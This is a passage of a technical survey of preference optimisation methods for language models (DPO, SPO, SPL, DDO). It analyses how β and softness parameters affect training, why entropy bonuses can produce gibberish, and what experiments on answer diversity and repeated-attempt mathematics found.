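If β acted only as a KL coefficient, the divergence would fall steadily down the table as β increased. But β also scales the gradient. The measurements at the start of training confirm this, since the initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2 per cent across a twentyfold range.

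To explain the shape, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient falls below a tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for the combined effect of noise, a falling learning rate and limited training time. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ = log(β/τ − 1)/β.

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is already too small at the start, and the policy should stay where it is. The largest Δ occurs at β ≈ 4.6τ. In the experiment, Δ peaked at a β between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies that τ is about 0.0006. Fitting the whole curve gives τ = 0.00064, though this isn't an independent check because both estimates use the same runs.

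The formula predicts the shape of the curve better than its height. At β = 0.0025 it predicts a Δ of 429 for a single pair, almost three times the measured average, so the fit needs a free vertical scale. The policy also moved noticeably at β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement. The formula is best read as a rough explanation of why a peak exists.

The proposed fix is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant:

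L = (1/β) log[(1 + exp(−βΔ))/2].

This loss has the same minimisers as DPO when any exist, but its gradient with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), without the extra factor of β in DPO's gradient. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2. With a uniform reference model and β = α, the new loss equals SPO's preference loss minus (log 2)/α, and its limit is the loss that SPO uses for α = 0. SPO therefore already has the property that Kruzhilov wants to add to DPO.

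Under SGD, the change is equivalent to multiplying DPO's learning rate by 1/β. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it produces better models, and a comparison over eight pairs of runs found no statistically significant difference once the learning rates were matched. Most developers won't see the problem, because they use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a factor of β common to every gradient cancels unless β is tiny. For two of the models, half of the cancellation would initially be lost at a β of roughly 10^−5 and 10^−6, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

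The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so it is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Two runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, used β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, and the second used half the learning rate of the first. Their validation losses differed by at most 0.005 after the first epoch, but the first policy ended with 2.9 times the divergence of the second. The first policy also had a lower length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers (49 per cent against 62 per cent).

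### Why papers disagree about the direction of β's effect

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* treats a larger β as a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, write nearly the opposite, that larger values force stronger updates and smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe β as a filter that removes pairs the policy already separates well.

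Both accounts are consistent with the gradient, but they fit different stages of training. Increasing β strengthens the gradient's push on a pair, βσ(−βΔ), until βΔ reaches about 1.28, the point at which the policy predicts the recorded winner with 78 per cent confidence. Above that, increasing β weakens the push. He and colleagues' account fits early training, when Δ is near zero and every pair is below the threshold. The KL account fits the end of training if the win rates p are reliable, when Δ = log[p/(1 − p)]/β.

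Fan and colleagues describe both sides of the threshold for SimPO, a method with no reference model that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. If the winner leads by 0.5 on that scale, the push is about 0.38 at β = 5 but only 0.07 at β = 10. If the policy still prefers the loser, the push is stronger at β = 10. They use this to explain results from an earlier method, β-DPO, in which the best β depended on the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43 to 37 to 33 per cent for pairs with a small reward gap, but rose from 7 to 28 to 31 per cent for pairs with a large gap.

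Several methods therefore give each pair its own β. In one, He et al. had three language models judge how large and how certain the difference between two answers was, then converted the judgements into β values from 0.03 to 0.3. Clear differences, such as a safety violation, receive a large β. With accurate win rates and unlimited training, this would do the opposite of what was intended, because an 80/20 preference leads to Δ = 4.6 at β = 0.3 and Δ = 46 at β = 0.03. So the method relies on training stopping early, as it usually does. AdamW doesn't cancel the intended effect, because it rescales the combined gradient and leaves the relative influence of the pairs in a batch unchanged. Compared with DPO using a single tuned β, the method improved the length-adjusted win rate for two of four models.

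*KL Penalty Control* adjusts β according to the policy's progress. For each pair, it lowers β if a slightly smaller value would increase the log-odds of the winner over the loser, and raises β if a slightly larger value would. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. For whole answers, the closed form of DPO's optimum reduces this test to checking the sign of Δ, so β falls on pairs where the policy has moved towards the winner and rises where it has moved towards the loser. The actual method works token by token, so it follows this rule only approximately.

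If SPO gave each pair its own α, it would no longer reach the softmax end point, even with unlimited data. In the running example, if α is 0.5 for B against C but 1 for the other two pairs, the optimal odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 9 to 1 for B over C and 6 to 1 for A over C, and no policy can have all three. SPO's symmetric weights μ don't move the end point. He and colleagues prove that a per-pair β is not equivalent to weighting the loss, and for an ideal learner this difference is a reason to prefer weights.

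### Answers that nobody compared

A dataset with two answers per prompt leaves out nearly everything the model could write. The preference loss doesn't fix the probabilities of these other answers, so those probabilities depend on where training starts and how the policy is parameterised.

Suppose the logits are free, A beats B once, and nobody compares C with anything. Training raises A's logit as much as it lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. If all three start with equal probability, then when Δ reaches 6.9, A has 97 per cent of the probability and C has 3 per cent. If A and B start at 1 per cent each and C at 98 per cent, the same Δ gives A 24 per cent and C 76 per cent.

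In a neural network, which has shared weights instead of free logits, the log-probability of an uncompared answer changes in proportion to the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of Δ. This product can be positive or negative. Kruzhilov writes out the corresponding sum for a batch, in which every other pair contributes to the change in one pair's Δ, weighted by how closely their gradients align. A pair's Δ can therefore move in the wrong direction because of training on the other pairs.

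Training can also lower the winning answer's probability, as long as it lowers the losing answer's probability more. Furuta and colleagues found that DPO lowered the log-probability of both winning and losing answers on two datasets. The lost probability must go to answers outside the comparison. Furuta and colleagues argue that this shift can be useful in open-ended tasks, where better answers may lie outside the dataset, but acknowledge that the drop may matter more in mathematics and programming.

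Shared parameters can also help by making single labels work like repeated ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a formal and an informal answer, and the formal one wins on 800 of them. A policy that could adjust only its overall formality would treat these as 1,000 labels on one question. The loss would have a finite minimum where the odds of a formal answer are 4^(1/α) to 1, as in the ideal theory. A network with enough capacity can instead memorise all 1,000 labels and increase every Δ without limit. How well α predicts the end point therefore depends on how much the network generalises before training stops.

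### What finite-sample guarantees promise

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives conditions under which a finite dataset is enough to get close to the right policy. It assumes that an ideal policy π* exists and that labellers prefer answer a to answer b with probability

π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ).

This is SPO's setting with γ in place of α, and π* is the softmax of r/γ. The first method in the paper, preference maximum likelihood, minimises γ times SPO's preference loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

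average KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ constant × (C/γ²) × log(N/δ)/n,

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies that the learner can choose from, and C measures how well the compared answers cover those that π* would give. One label per pair is enough, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The factor 1/γ² arises because the policy divides any error in the estimated log-odds by γ. Suppose that two thirds of labellers prefer A to B and we collect 90 labels. The estimated log-odds will typically be off by about 0.22. With γ = 1, the policy's odds of A over B typically fall between 1.6 and 2.5 to 1, around a target of 2 to 1. With γ = 0.1, the target is 1,024 to 1, and the typical range is from about 110 to about 9,600. The KL error grows roughly with the square of the policy's error in log-odds, so it is proportional to 1/(γ²n).

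The assumptions rule out unlimited growth of Δ. The set of policies must be finite and contain π*, and every policy must keep the log-probability of each answer within R of that policy's average for the prompt, so no log-odds can exceed 2R. The guarantee applies to the best-fitting policy in this set, and doesn't imply that Δ would stop growing in a network trained on single labels. The hidden constant in the bound also grows exponentially with R. For a given set of rewards, a smaller γ makes π* more lopsided, which requires a larger R, so the bound can worsen much faster than 1/γ².

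For a language model, the bound is also far too loose as a numerical estimate. Kruzhilov's main runs trained 33 million parameters. At 16 bits each, log N is about 366 million, and dividing by 36,299 comparisons gives roughly 10,000 nats before including the other factors.

*Beyond RLHF* proves the same rate for two methods that train a reward model first. Preference distillation uses the reward model's predicted preferences as soft labels. The other method, reverse KL minimisation, maximises the learned reward plus γ times the entropy. Its bound has a separate term for each stage of training:

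log(N/δ)/n + (C′/γ²) × log(M/δ)/n,

where M is the number of possible reward models and C′ is their coverage coefficient. The factor 1/γ² now applies only to the reward model, which may belong to a much smaller set than the policy.

The paper presents this as a theoretical explanation for why RLHF often outperforms DPO. The explanation is plausible, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error, and the advantage depends on reward models being simpler to learn than policies. The analysis also omits the KL penalty that all these methods use in practice.

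A toy experiment in the same paper, with a vocabulary of ten and randomly chosen policies, compares the entropy bonus with ordinary RLHF. As the number of comparisons grew, the reverse KL method's error fell towards zero. RLHF's error levelled off above zero, even with the best β for each sample size, because a large β kept the policy near the reference model and a small β made it nearly deterministic.

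## Why can a softmax over all possible texts produce gibberish?

The toy experiment in *Beyond RLHF* used a vocabulary of ten, whereas Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Llama-2 can therefore write 32,000^100, or about 10^450, different texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. The softmax of r/α gives each meaningless text a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that their total probability can be close to 1.

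Suppose that m texts all have the same reward r. Their combined weight in the softmax is

m × exp(r/α) = exp((r + α log m)/α),

so the group gets as much probability as a single text with reward r + α log m. For all texts of 100 tokens, log m is about 1,037. At α = 1, one good text therefore needs a reward about 1,037 higher than the rest to hold half the probability.

Human comparisons don't produce leads of that size. With a lead of 10, the good text already wins 99.995 per cent of its comparisons with gibberish, but at α = 1 its probability under the softmax would be about 10^(−446). If labellers press the wrong button once in 100 comparisons, even an obvious winner has a lead of only 4.6 in the recorded labels.

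A smaller α reduces the advantage, α log m, that gibberish gets from outnumbering good texts. A reward lead of 10 is enough to overcome it if α is below 10/1,037, or about 0.01. But at α = 0.01 the policy turns a 2 to 1 preference between two good texts into odds of about 10^30 to 1, which removes practically all the softness α was meant to provide.

Having many good texts helps only a little. If five tokens were acceptable at every position, there would be 5^100 good texts, and the lead they need would fall from 1,037 to 876. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 32,000, so among texts with equal rewards, a sample from the softmax is nearly always one of the longest allowed.

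The same arithmetic applies to ordinary prose. Suppose labellers prefer a short, direct answer to each of 1,000 rambling ones by 10 to 1. At α = 1, the policy rambles 99 per cent of the time.

### Training a model towards the softmax

Xiao and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024, when they trained models to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1, an objective whose optimum is the softmax of r. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token it writes. A model that chose evenly among k tokens at every step would have a perplexity of k. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,343.56 with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 under RLHF with a KL penalty. Llama-2-7B reached 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 under RLHF.

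They suspect that the gibberish comes from the number of possible responses and from a reward model that may not generalise to meaningless text. The number of responses explains only part of what they saw. An ideal softmax over rewards of ordinary size would produce nearly random tokens, with a perplexity close to the vocabulary size, which is 50,272 for OPT and 32,000 for Llama-2. Neither model's perplexity reached that level, and Llama-2's hardly changed. One of Llama-2's printed samples repeats a sentence about where birds like to live and then the word "thank", over and over. A random draw from all possible texts would not look like this, so the reward model or the training algorithm probably contributed.

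Conditional preference matching is a remedy that trains the policy to match preferences only among meaningful texts. A text counts as meaningful if the reference model gives it at least a certain probability. The training objective keeps the entropy bonus for these texts and applies a KL penalty to the others. At the optimum, a meaningful text has a weight of exp(r) and any other text has a weight of π_ref exp(r). The odds between two meaningful texts therefore still match the labellers' preferences. The reference probabilities of the meaningless texts add up to less than 1, so these texts no longer dominate just because there are so many of them.

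The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. No more than ten whole responses can each have a probability of at least 0.1, so the threshold presumably applied to single tokens. In that case, an answer's weight at the optimum is exp(r) multiplied by the reference probabilities of all its tokens that fall below the threshold. If neither of two answers contains such a token, their odds match the labellers' odds exactly, but a single unusual word can greatly lower an answer's share.

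To test the method, Xiao and colleagues had the trained model write two answers to each prompt. They compared the policy's preference between the two with the reward model's preference, using KL divergence, and averaged the result over prompts. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with the reward model's scores left at their original scale:

| Training | Matching divergence | Perplexity | Average length in tokens | Entropy |
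|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 |

The best threshold lowered the divergence by 29 per cent, from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the headline improvement was 41 per cent, from 1.16 to 0.68, but that run used rewards multiplied by ten. At the original reward scale, the divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

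Even the improved policies match preferences poorly. If the reward model prefers one answer 80/20 and the policy gives both equal probability, the divergence on that pair is only 0.22. A policy would get a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave an answer that the reward model prefers just 21 per cent of the time. Differences in length may again explain much of the mismatch.

It is also odd that a method with an entropy bonus lowered the entropy. The entropy figures must be per token, because an answer of 108 tokens with a total entropy of 1.05 would have a perplexity close to 1. Multiplied by length, they come to about 113 nats per answer for ordinary RLHF and 201 for a threshold of 0.3. The policy seems to have increased its entropy bonus by writing longer answers instead of more varied ones, as we would expect from the counting argument. At a threshold of 0.1, an entropy of 0.56 alongside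 a perplexity of 10.73 suggests that most answers were very predictable and a few were close to noise.

### Entropy bonuses and long texts

Work on mathematical reasoning has run into the same difficulty. In robotics and games, an entropy bonus often helps an agent to explore. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a bound on how far a policy trained with such a bonus can fall short of the best possible reward. One term of the bound comes from the bonus itself:

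λ × (log of the number of possible responses − log of the number of optimal responses),

where λ is the weight of the bonus. This is the lead that good texts needed in the calculation above, with λ in place of α. Shen also ran a simulation with 100,000 possible actions. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when fewer than five were.

*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem one token at a time. If the bonus moves a small probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, the chance of writing T tokens without an invalid one is (1 − ε)^T. When ε is one in 1,000, that chance is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.03 per cent for 8,192.

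When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on competition mathematics with a limit of 512 tokens, small entropy bonuses improved accuracy, but with limits of 4,096 or more, every bonus tested lowered it. On an arithmetic puzzle with a limit of 512 tokens, a bonus with a weight of 0.01 cut accuracy from 64.12 per cent to almost zero. The preference-matching theorem requires a weight of 1, although rewards in these tasks are 0 or 1 and so are not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

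Both papers address this by measuring entropy only among tokens that are already plausible under the model. Huang and colleagues' more successful version uses the smallest set of tokens that together have 99 per cent of the probability. They also tested it on preference data, using a learned reward model to score the answers. The average reward was 3.24 without an entropy bonus, 3.19 with an ordinary bonus and 3.88 with the restricted one. For a 7B model the differences were smaller (2.88, 2.87 and 3.03). These results show that restricting the entropy can raise the reward, but not that the policy matches anyone's preferences. The optimum under the restricted bonus is also not the softmax of r/α.

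Researchers have not settled how useful entropy bonuses are. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found training very sensitive to the bonus's weight, with entropy exploding at 0.005 but not at 0.001. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that some successful training methods use a bonus and others don't.

### How a reference model cancels the advantage of numbers

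RLHF with a KL penalty avoids gibberish because it multiplies each text's weight by its reference probability. Suppose the reference model splits a total probability of g equally among m texts, each with reward r. Each text has a weight of (g/m) exp(r/β), so their total weight is g exp(r/β), which does not depend on m. If the reference model writes gibberish once in 1,000 answers, and gibberish has lower rewards than other texts, the trained policy writes it even less often.

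Methods that give the reference model a smaller weight lose part of this protection. In SPL, the method that uses α for entropy and a separate β for the reference model, the same group behaves like a single text with a reward of

r + β log g + (α − β) log m.

When β = α, as in DPO, the last term disappears. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 0.9 × 1,037, or about 934. Lowering β in SPL brings the policy closer to the labellers' odds between any two answers, but it also gives the number of bad answers more influence. An equal split among the m texts is the worst case. Real language models assign much more probability to some kinds of gibberish than to others, so the actual term would be smaller.

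### SPO's penalty on the policy's own answers

SPO's preference loss is the case β = 0, where the reference model provides no protection against gibberish. Theorem 1 assumes that every pair of texts has some chance of appearing in the data. Most possible pairs consist of two strings of gibberish, and if they could all appear, the ideal policy at α = 1 would write gibberish. Real datasets contain hardly any such pairs, so the preference loss does not determine the probability of gibberish.

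SPO relies on its KL term to keep that probability low. *Soft Preference Optimization* argues that DPO regularises the policy only on answers in the dataset, which are a tiny part of what the model could write, so its other outputs can drift until they are incoherent. SPO therefore penalises divergence from the reference model on answers that the current policy writes. If the policy produced gibberish half the time and the reference model did so once in 1,000 answers, the KL term would be at least about 2.8, however many kinds of gibberish there are. Producing gibberish would not lower the preference loss, because that loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of winners and losers.

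No one can compute the KL divergence exactly, since it is a sum over all texts. The simplest estimate is log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for an answer y sampled from the policy. This is correct on average, but it is noisy and can even be negative. SPO's estimate instead sums the exact next-token divergence at each position in the answer. This takes little extra computation, because the network produces all the next-token probabilities anyway.

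The chain rule makes the position-by-position estimate correct on average for answers from the current policy, although the preprint calls it biased and says that its lower variance is worth the bias. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove that its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. When they compared a GPT-2 model before and after DPO training, both methods gave an average divergence of 6.76. With one answer per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for the position-by-position one.

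The bias is in the gradient. Suppose the policy and the reference model both start an answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" they continue identically, but after "No" their continuations diverge by 2 nats. The total divergence is 1 nat, and the policy could lower it by saying "No" less often. If training treats the sampled answers as fixed, the gradient of the position-by-position estimate doesn't push the policy to do this, because the two models already agree on the first word. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies this omission. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the full gradient penalises each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, while the token-level gradient counts only the divergence at the token itself. SPO's algorithm appears to use the token-level gradient, which would discourage the policy from continuing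 strangely after an unusual word, but not from choosing words that lead to strange continuations.

Because generating answers is slow, SPO also reuses each batch for many training steps, so many of the answers come from an outdated policy. Amini and colleagues show how to correct for this by multiplying each answer's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The same correction restores the missing part of the gradient, but SPO's formula doesn't include the correction. This ratio of probabilities can also be unstable for long answers. If the probability of every token rises by 1 per cent, the ratio for a 300-token answer is about 20.

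In the SPO preprint's comparison of regularisers, the KL term on the policy's own answers had a win rate of 60.8 per cent. The three alternatives used only answers from the dataset:

| Regulariser on dataset answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the winning answer | 54.1% |
| Next-token divergences, summed over each answer | 59.7% |
| Log-ratio of policy to reference, multiplied by that ratio | 59.9% |

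The gap between 60.8 and 59.9 is weak evidence for SPO's approach. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the preprint reports the best epoch for each method. The last alternative would also estimate the same KL divergence as SPO's term if the dataset's answers came from the reference model, so it isn't confined to the dataset in quite the sense the preprint's argument requires. The test also didn't measure how often each model wrote nonsense, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

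### Near-duplicate answers

Good answers also gain probability when they can be worded in several ways. As with the exact copy of A in the discussion of Luce's axiom, a second equivalent wording of A changes the split at α = 1 from 60/30/10 to 75/19/6. Adding the second wording has the same effect as adding α log 2 to A's reward, so it matters more when α is large. A's total share rises from 47 to 64 per cent at α = 2, but only from 99.90 to 99.95 per cent at α = 0.1.

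A reference model can cancel the effect of the duplicate. If it gave A, B and C a third each, and now gives each of the two wordings of A a sixth, RLHF with β = 1 still leads to 60% for A (both wordings combined), 30% for B and 10% for C.

Duplicates can also distort the rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when a reward model is fit by maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards, adding a near-copy of an answer can change the learned rewards substantially, even if every recorded win rate is accurate. This happens because the fit ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset, and a copy changes that average.

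For example, suppose a mixed group of labellers prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 85 per cent. If we count each answer as winning 50 per cent of the time against itself, A's average win rate is 56.7 per cent and B's is 58.3 per cent, so B gets the highest reward. If we add a copy of A, A's average falls to 55 per cent and B's to 53.8 per cent, so A now gets the highest reward. B's average falls further because B wins only 40 per cent of the time against the copy, while A wins 50 per cent.

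To solve this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have alone. They prove that adding a sufficiently close copy changes the learned rewards little, provided that annotators value similar answers similarly.

They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts and also played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but those about art overtook them once the dataset contained near-copies. With the weighted method, the rewards stayed about the same. They built the example to show the problem and don't claim to know how common it is in real datasets. Their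 theory also needs many comparisons of each pair, while most real answers appear in only one comparison.

This method makes the rewards robust to copies, but not the softmax. It is supposed to give both wordings of A nearly the same reward, so a softmax of those rewards still gives A 75 per cent in total. Using the same weights in SPO's preference loss wouldn't help either. Each pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights, and symmetric weights like this don't change SPO's end point when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. To restore 60/30/10, the weights would have to multiply the policy's target directly, so that each wording of A counts half. The target would then be proportional to w(y) exp(r(y)/α), where w(y) is the answer's weight. This is the optimum of RLHF with β = α and a reference model proportional to w.

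## What have experiments found when softness was varied?

Experiments on softness have measured how well judges like a policy's answers, how varied the answers are and, rarely, whether the policy's odds match the theory's prediction. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another, as when it always gives the same excellent answer and so has a high win rate but no diversity. Many win rates have been published, but few come from experiments that varied α. The evidence on diversity is better, and includes several sweeps of α. There is very little evidence on whether trained policies approach the softmax of r/α.

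### SPO's win rates

The 2024 preprint of *Soft Preference Optimization* (SPO) reports win rates but no measure of diversity. Its main experiment trained Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a question-answering dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. SPO won 61.63 per cent of these comparisons and DPO won 59.16 per cent. After an adjustment for the judge's bias towards long answers, the figures were 56.25 and 51.26 per cent.

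The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the unadjusted gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, though the adjusted gap is twice as large. Choosing each method's best epoch on the same benchmark also tends to inflate every score. SPO won 60.83 per cent without the weights μ. If the weights helped, they did so by changing the path of training, because they do not change the ideal end point.

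These results provide little evidence about the effect of softness, because the preprint doesn't give a separate win rate for each α it tried, and even the largest, 0.1, leads to a nearly deterministic ideal policy.

A smaller experiment used a 110-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. GPT-4o ranked groups of four stories by how well they would suit high-school students. The table gives win rates against a model fine-tuned on the top-ranked stories alone. S-DPO is a variant of DPO that contrasts one winner with several losers.

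| Method | Trained on full rankings | Trained on the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| SPO without weights | – | 67.8% |
| DPO, ranking version | 67.0% | – |
| S-DPO | 55.1% | 66.0% |

The standard errors are up to 1.5 points, so SPO and DPO are hard to tell apart on rankings. All the SPO runs used α = 0.001.

How the researchers filtered these data also affects softness. GPT-4o ranked every group twice, with the stories in opposite orders, and the researchers kept only the 5,000 of 25,000 groups whose two rankings agreed. This makes preferences look firmer than they are. If two judgements of a pair are independent, the odds among the judgements that agree are the square of the original odds, so filtering pairs this way has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving α.

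### Chat answers under Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues varied softness by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with SPL, the method that gives entropy and the reference model separate weights. They kept β at 0.1 and set α/β to 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11. A ratio of 1 is DPO, and a ratio of 11 gives α = 1.1, slightly softer than preference matching. For comparison, they sampled from the DPO model at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also tried higher temperatures with three rules that exclude unlikely tokens (top-k, top-p and min-p).

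They measured quality by the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical queries; by the average score from a separate reward model; and by the probability the reference model assigned to the answers. To measure diversity, they generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared the answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and used GPT-4o-mini to rate how far the answers disagreed and how much their content differed.

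This gives nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. SPL achieved a better trade-off than plain temperature scaling on all nine, and than every sampling rule on six. Theory gives some reason to expect this. The ideal SPL policy has the highest possible entropy for its average reward and its average log-probability under the reference model, so changing the temperature could at best equal it. However, none of the three diversity measures is entropy, and two depend on another language model's judgement.

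Quality eventually fell as α rose, and Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best somewhere between DPO and α = 1. The rating for varied content also fell at the highest temperatures, partly because the judge tended to rate poor answers as less diverse.

The results at the highest setting tested, α/β = 11, suggest that the trained models were far from the theoretical optimum. At this setting, the ideal SPL policy is the ideal DPO policy with every answer's probability raised to the power 1/11 and renormalised. An answer that was a million times less likely than another becomes only about 3.5 times less likely, and there are so many unlikely texts that the ideal policy would write gibberish. The trained model's answers got worse but never became mostly nonsense. The preference pairs contained hardly any gibberish for the loss to promote, and training lasted only 5,000 steps, so the model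 probably kept most of the reference model's behaviour. SPL's usefulness at high α therefore seems to depend on training stopping short of the theoretical optimum.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

Diversity can help when a model may try a problem many times and a checker can recognise a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, again with β = 0.1. They then sampled 128 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in the harder MATH dataset. A GSM8K problem counted as hard if an existing Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution among the 128.

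| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | DPO, temperature 1.2 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| MATH medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

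On hard GSM8K problems, SPL with α/β = 1.1 beat DPO by 10 percentage points and the best temperature-scaled version by 4 points. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. At α/β = 1.2, SPL did worse than DPO on the same problems, but on hard MATH problems 1.2 was the better setting. Plain DPO was best on all the medium problems and on easy GSM8K problems. With a single attempt, accuracy on easy GSM8K problems fell from 34 per cent under DPO to 24 per cent under SPL with α/β = 1.1.

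Softness helps when a model gets many attempts at each problem, because it spreads successes over more problems. On hard GSM8K problems, DPO's attempts succeeded 1.43 per cent of the time on average. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, 128 attempts would solve 84 per cent of them. DPO solved only 49 per cent, so its successes must have been concentrated on some problems. SPL succeeded less often per attempt, at 1.24 per cent on average, but solved 58 per cent of the problems within 128 attempts.

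Slocum and colleagues explain the effect with the formula for the chance of at least one success in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success per attempt. Suppose a softer policy lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3 on an easy problem and raises it from 0.001 to 0.01 on a hard one. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate falls from 25 to 16 per cent. With 128 attempts, the softer policy still solves the easy problem almost every time, and it raises the chance of solving the hard one from 12 to 72 per cent. The best softness for any single problem is the one that maximises p, whatever N is, but a large N changes which problems affect the average most.

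The evidence that SPL works better than changing the temperature is weaker than the evidence that it works better than DPO. The experiment sampled 200 problems from each dataset, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. All the methods were tested on the same problems, which makes the differences somewhat more reliable, but a lead of 4 points could still be due to chance. When both methods also used min-p, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

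Such small changes in α also had surprisingly large effects. With β = 0.1, the two SPL settings are α = 0.11 and α = 0.12. When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ideal policy at these values is almost as deterministic as under DPO. The length of the solutions may explain the sensitivity. Under DPO, one long solution can easily be e^50 times less likely than another. Going from α/β = 1 to 1.1 multiplies the less likely solution's relative probability by about 94, and a model can produce a great many such solutions.

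### Agents with several ways to succeed

Many tasks for AI agents have several good solutions and no reason to prefer one over another. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, train a model to keep several of them available. A larger model first returns to an intermediate point in a successful run, tries other actions from there and records whether each leads to success. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) then sets a target for the probabilities of the successful actions:

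q(y) = π_ref(y)^c / Σ π_ref(y′)^c,

where the sum covers the successful actions and c lies between 0 and 1. If the reference model favours one successful action over another by 9 to 1, the target odds are 9 to 1 at c = 1, 3 to 1 at c = 0.5 and even at c = 0. (The paper writes α for c, although a smaller value gives a flatter target.) The successful actions all have the same reward, so an ideal SPL policy with β/α = c would give them the same odds. DDO's default of c = 0.5 therefore corresponds to SPL with α/β = 2.

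Ko and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on following instructions in a grid world (BabyAI), on a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules (BabaIsAI) and on a simulated online shop (WebShop). They measured coverage as the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. The averages over the three tasks were:

| Method | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66% | 0.36 |
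| DPO, temperature 0.6 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO, temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| DDO, temperature 0.6 | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO reduced coverage and DDO increased it. In Ko and colleagues' figures, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 brought DPO's coverage close to DDO's and lowered its success rate by only one point, although they conclude that a higher temperature increases coverage but reduces success. DDO has a clearer advantage in success rate. Part of that advantage comes from the data, since training on the branching runs instead of separately sampled ones raised DPO's success rate by 8 points on BabyAI and 16 on BabaIsAI. The WebShop results are the least certain, because the success rates come from 50 shopping sessions and the coverage from only three.

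A sweep over c on BabyAI found that the flattest target was not the best:

| c | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (keeps the reference odds) | 90% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.52 |
| 0 (even odds) | 87% | 0.48 |

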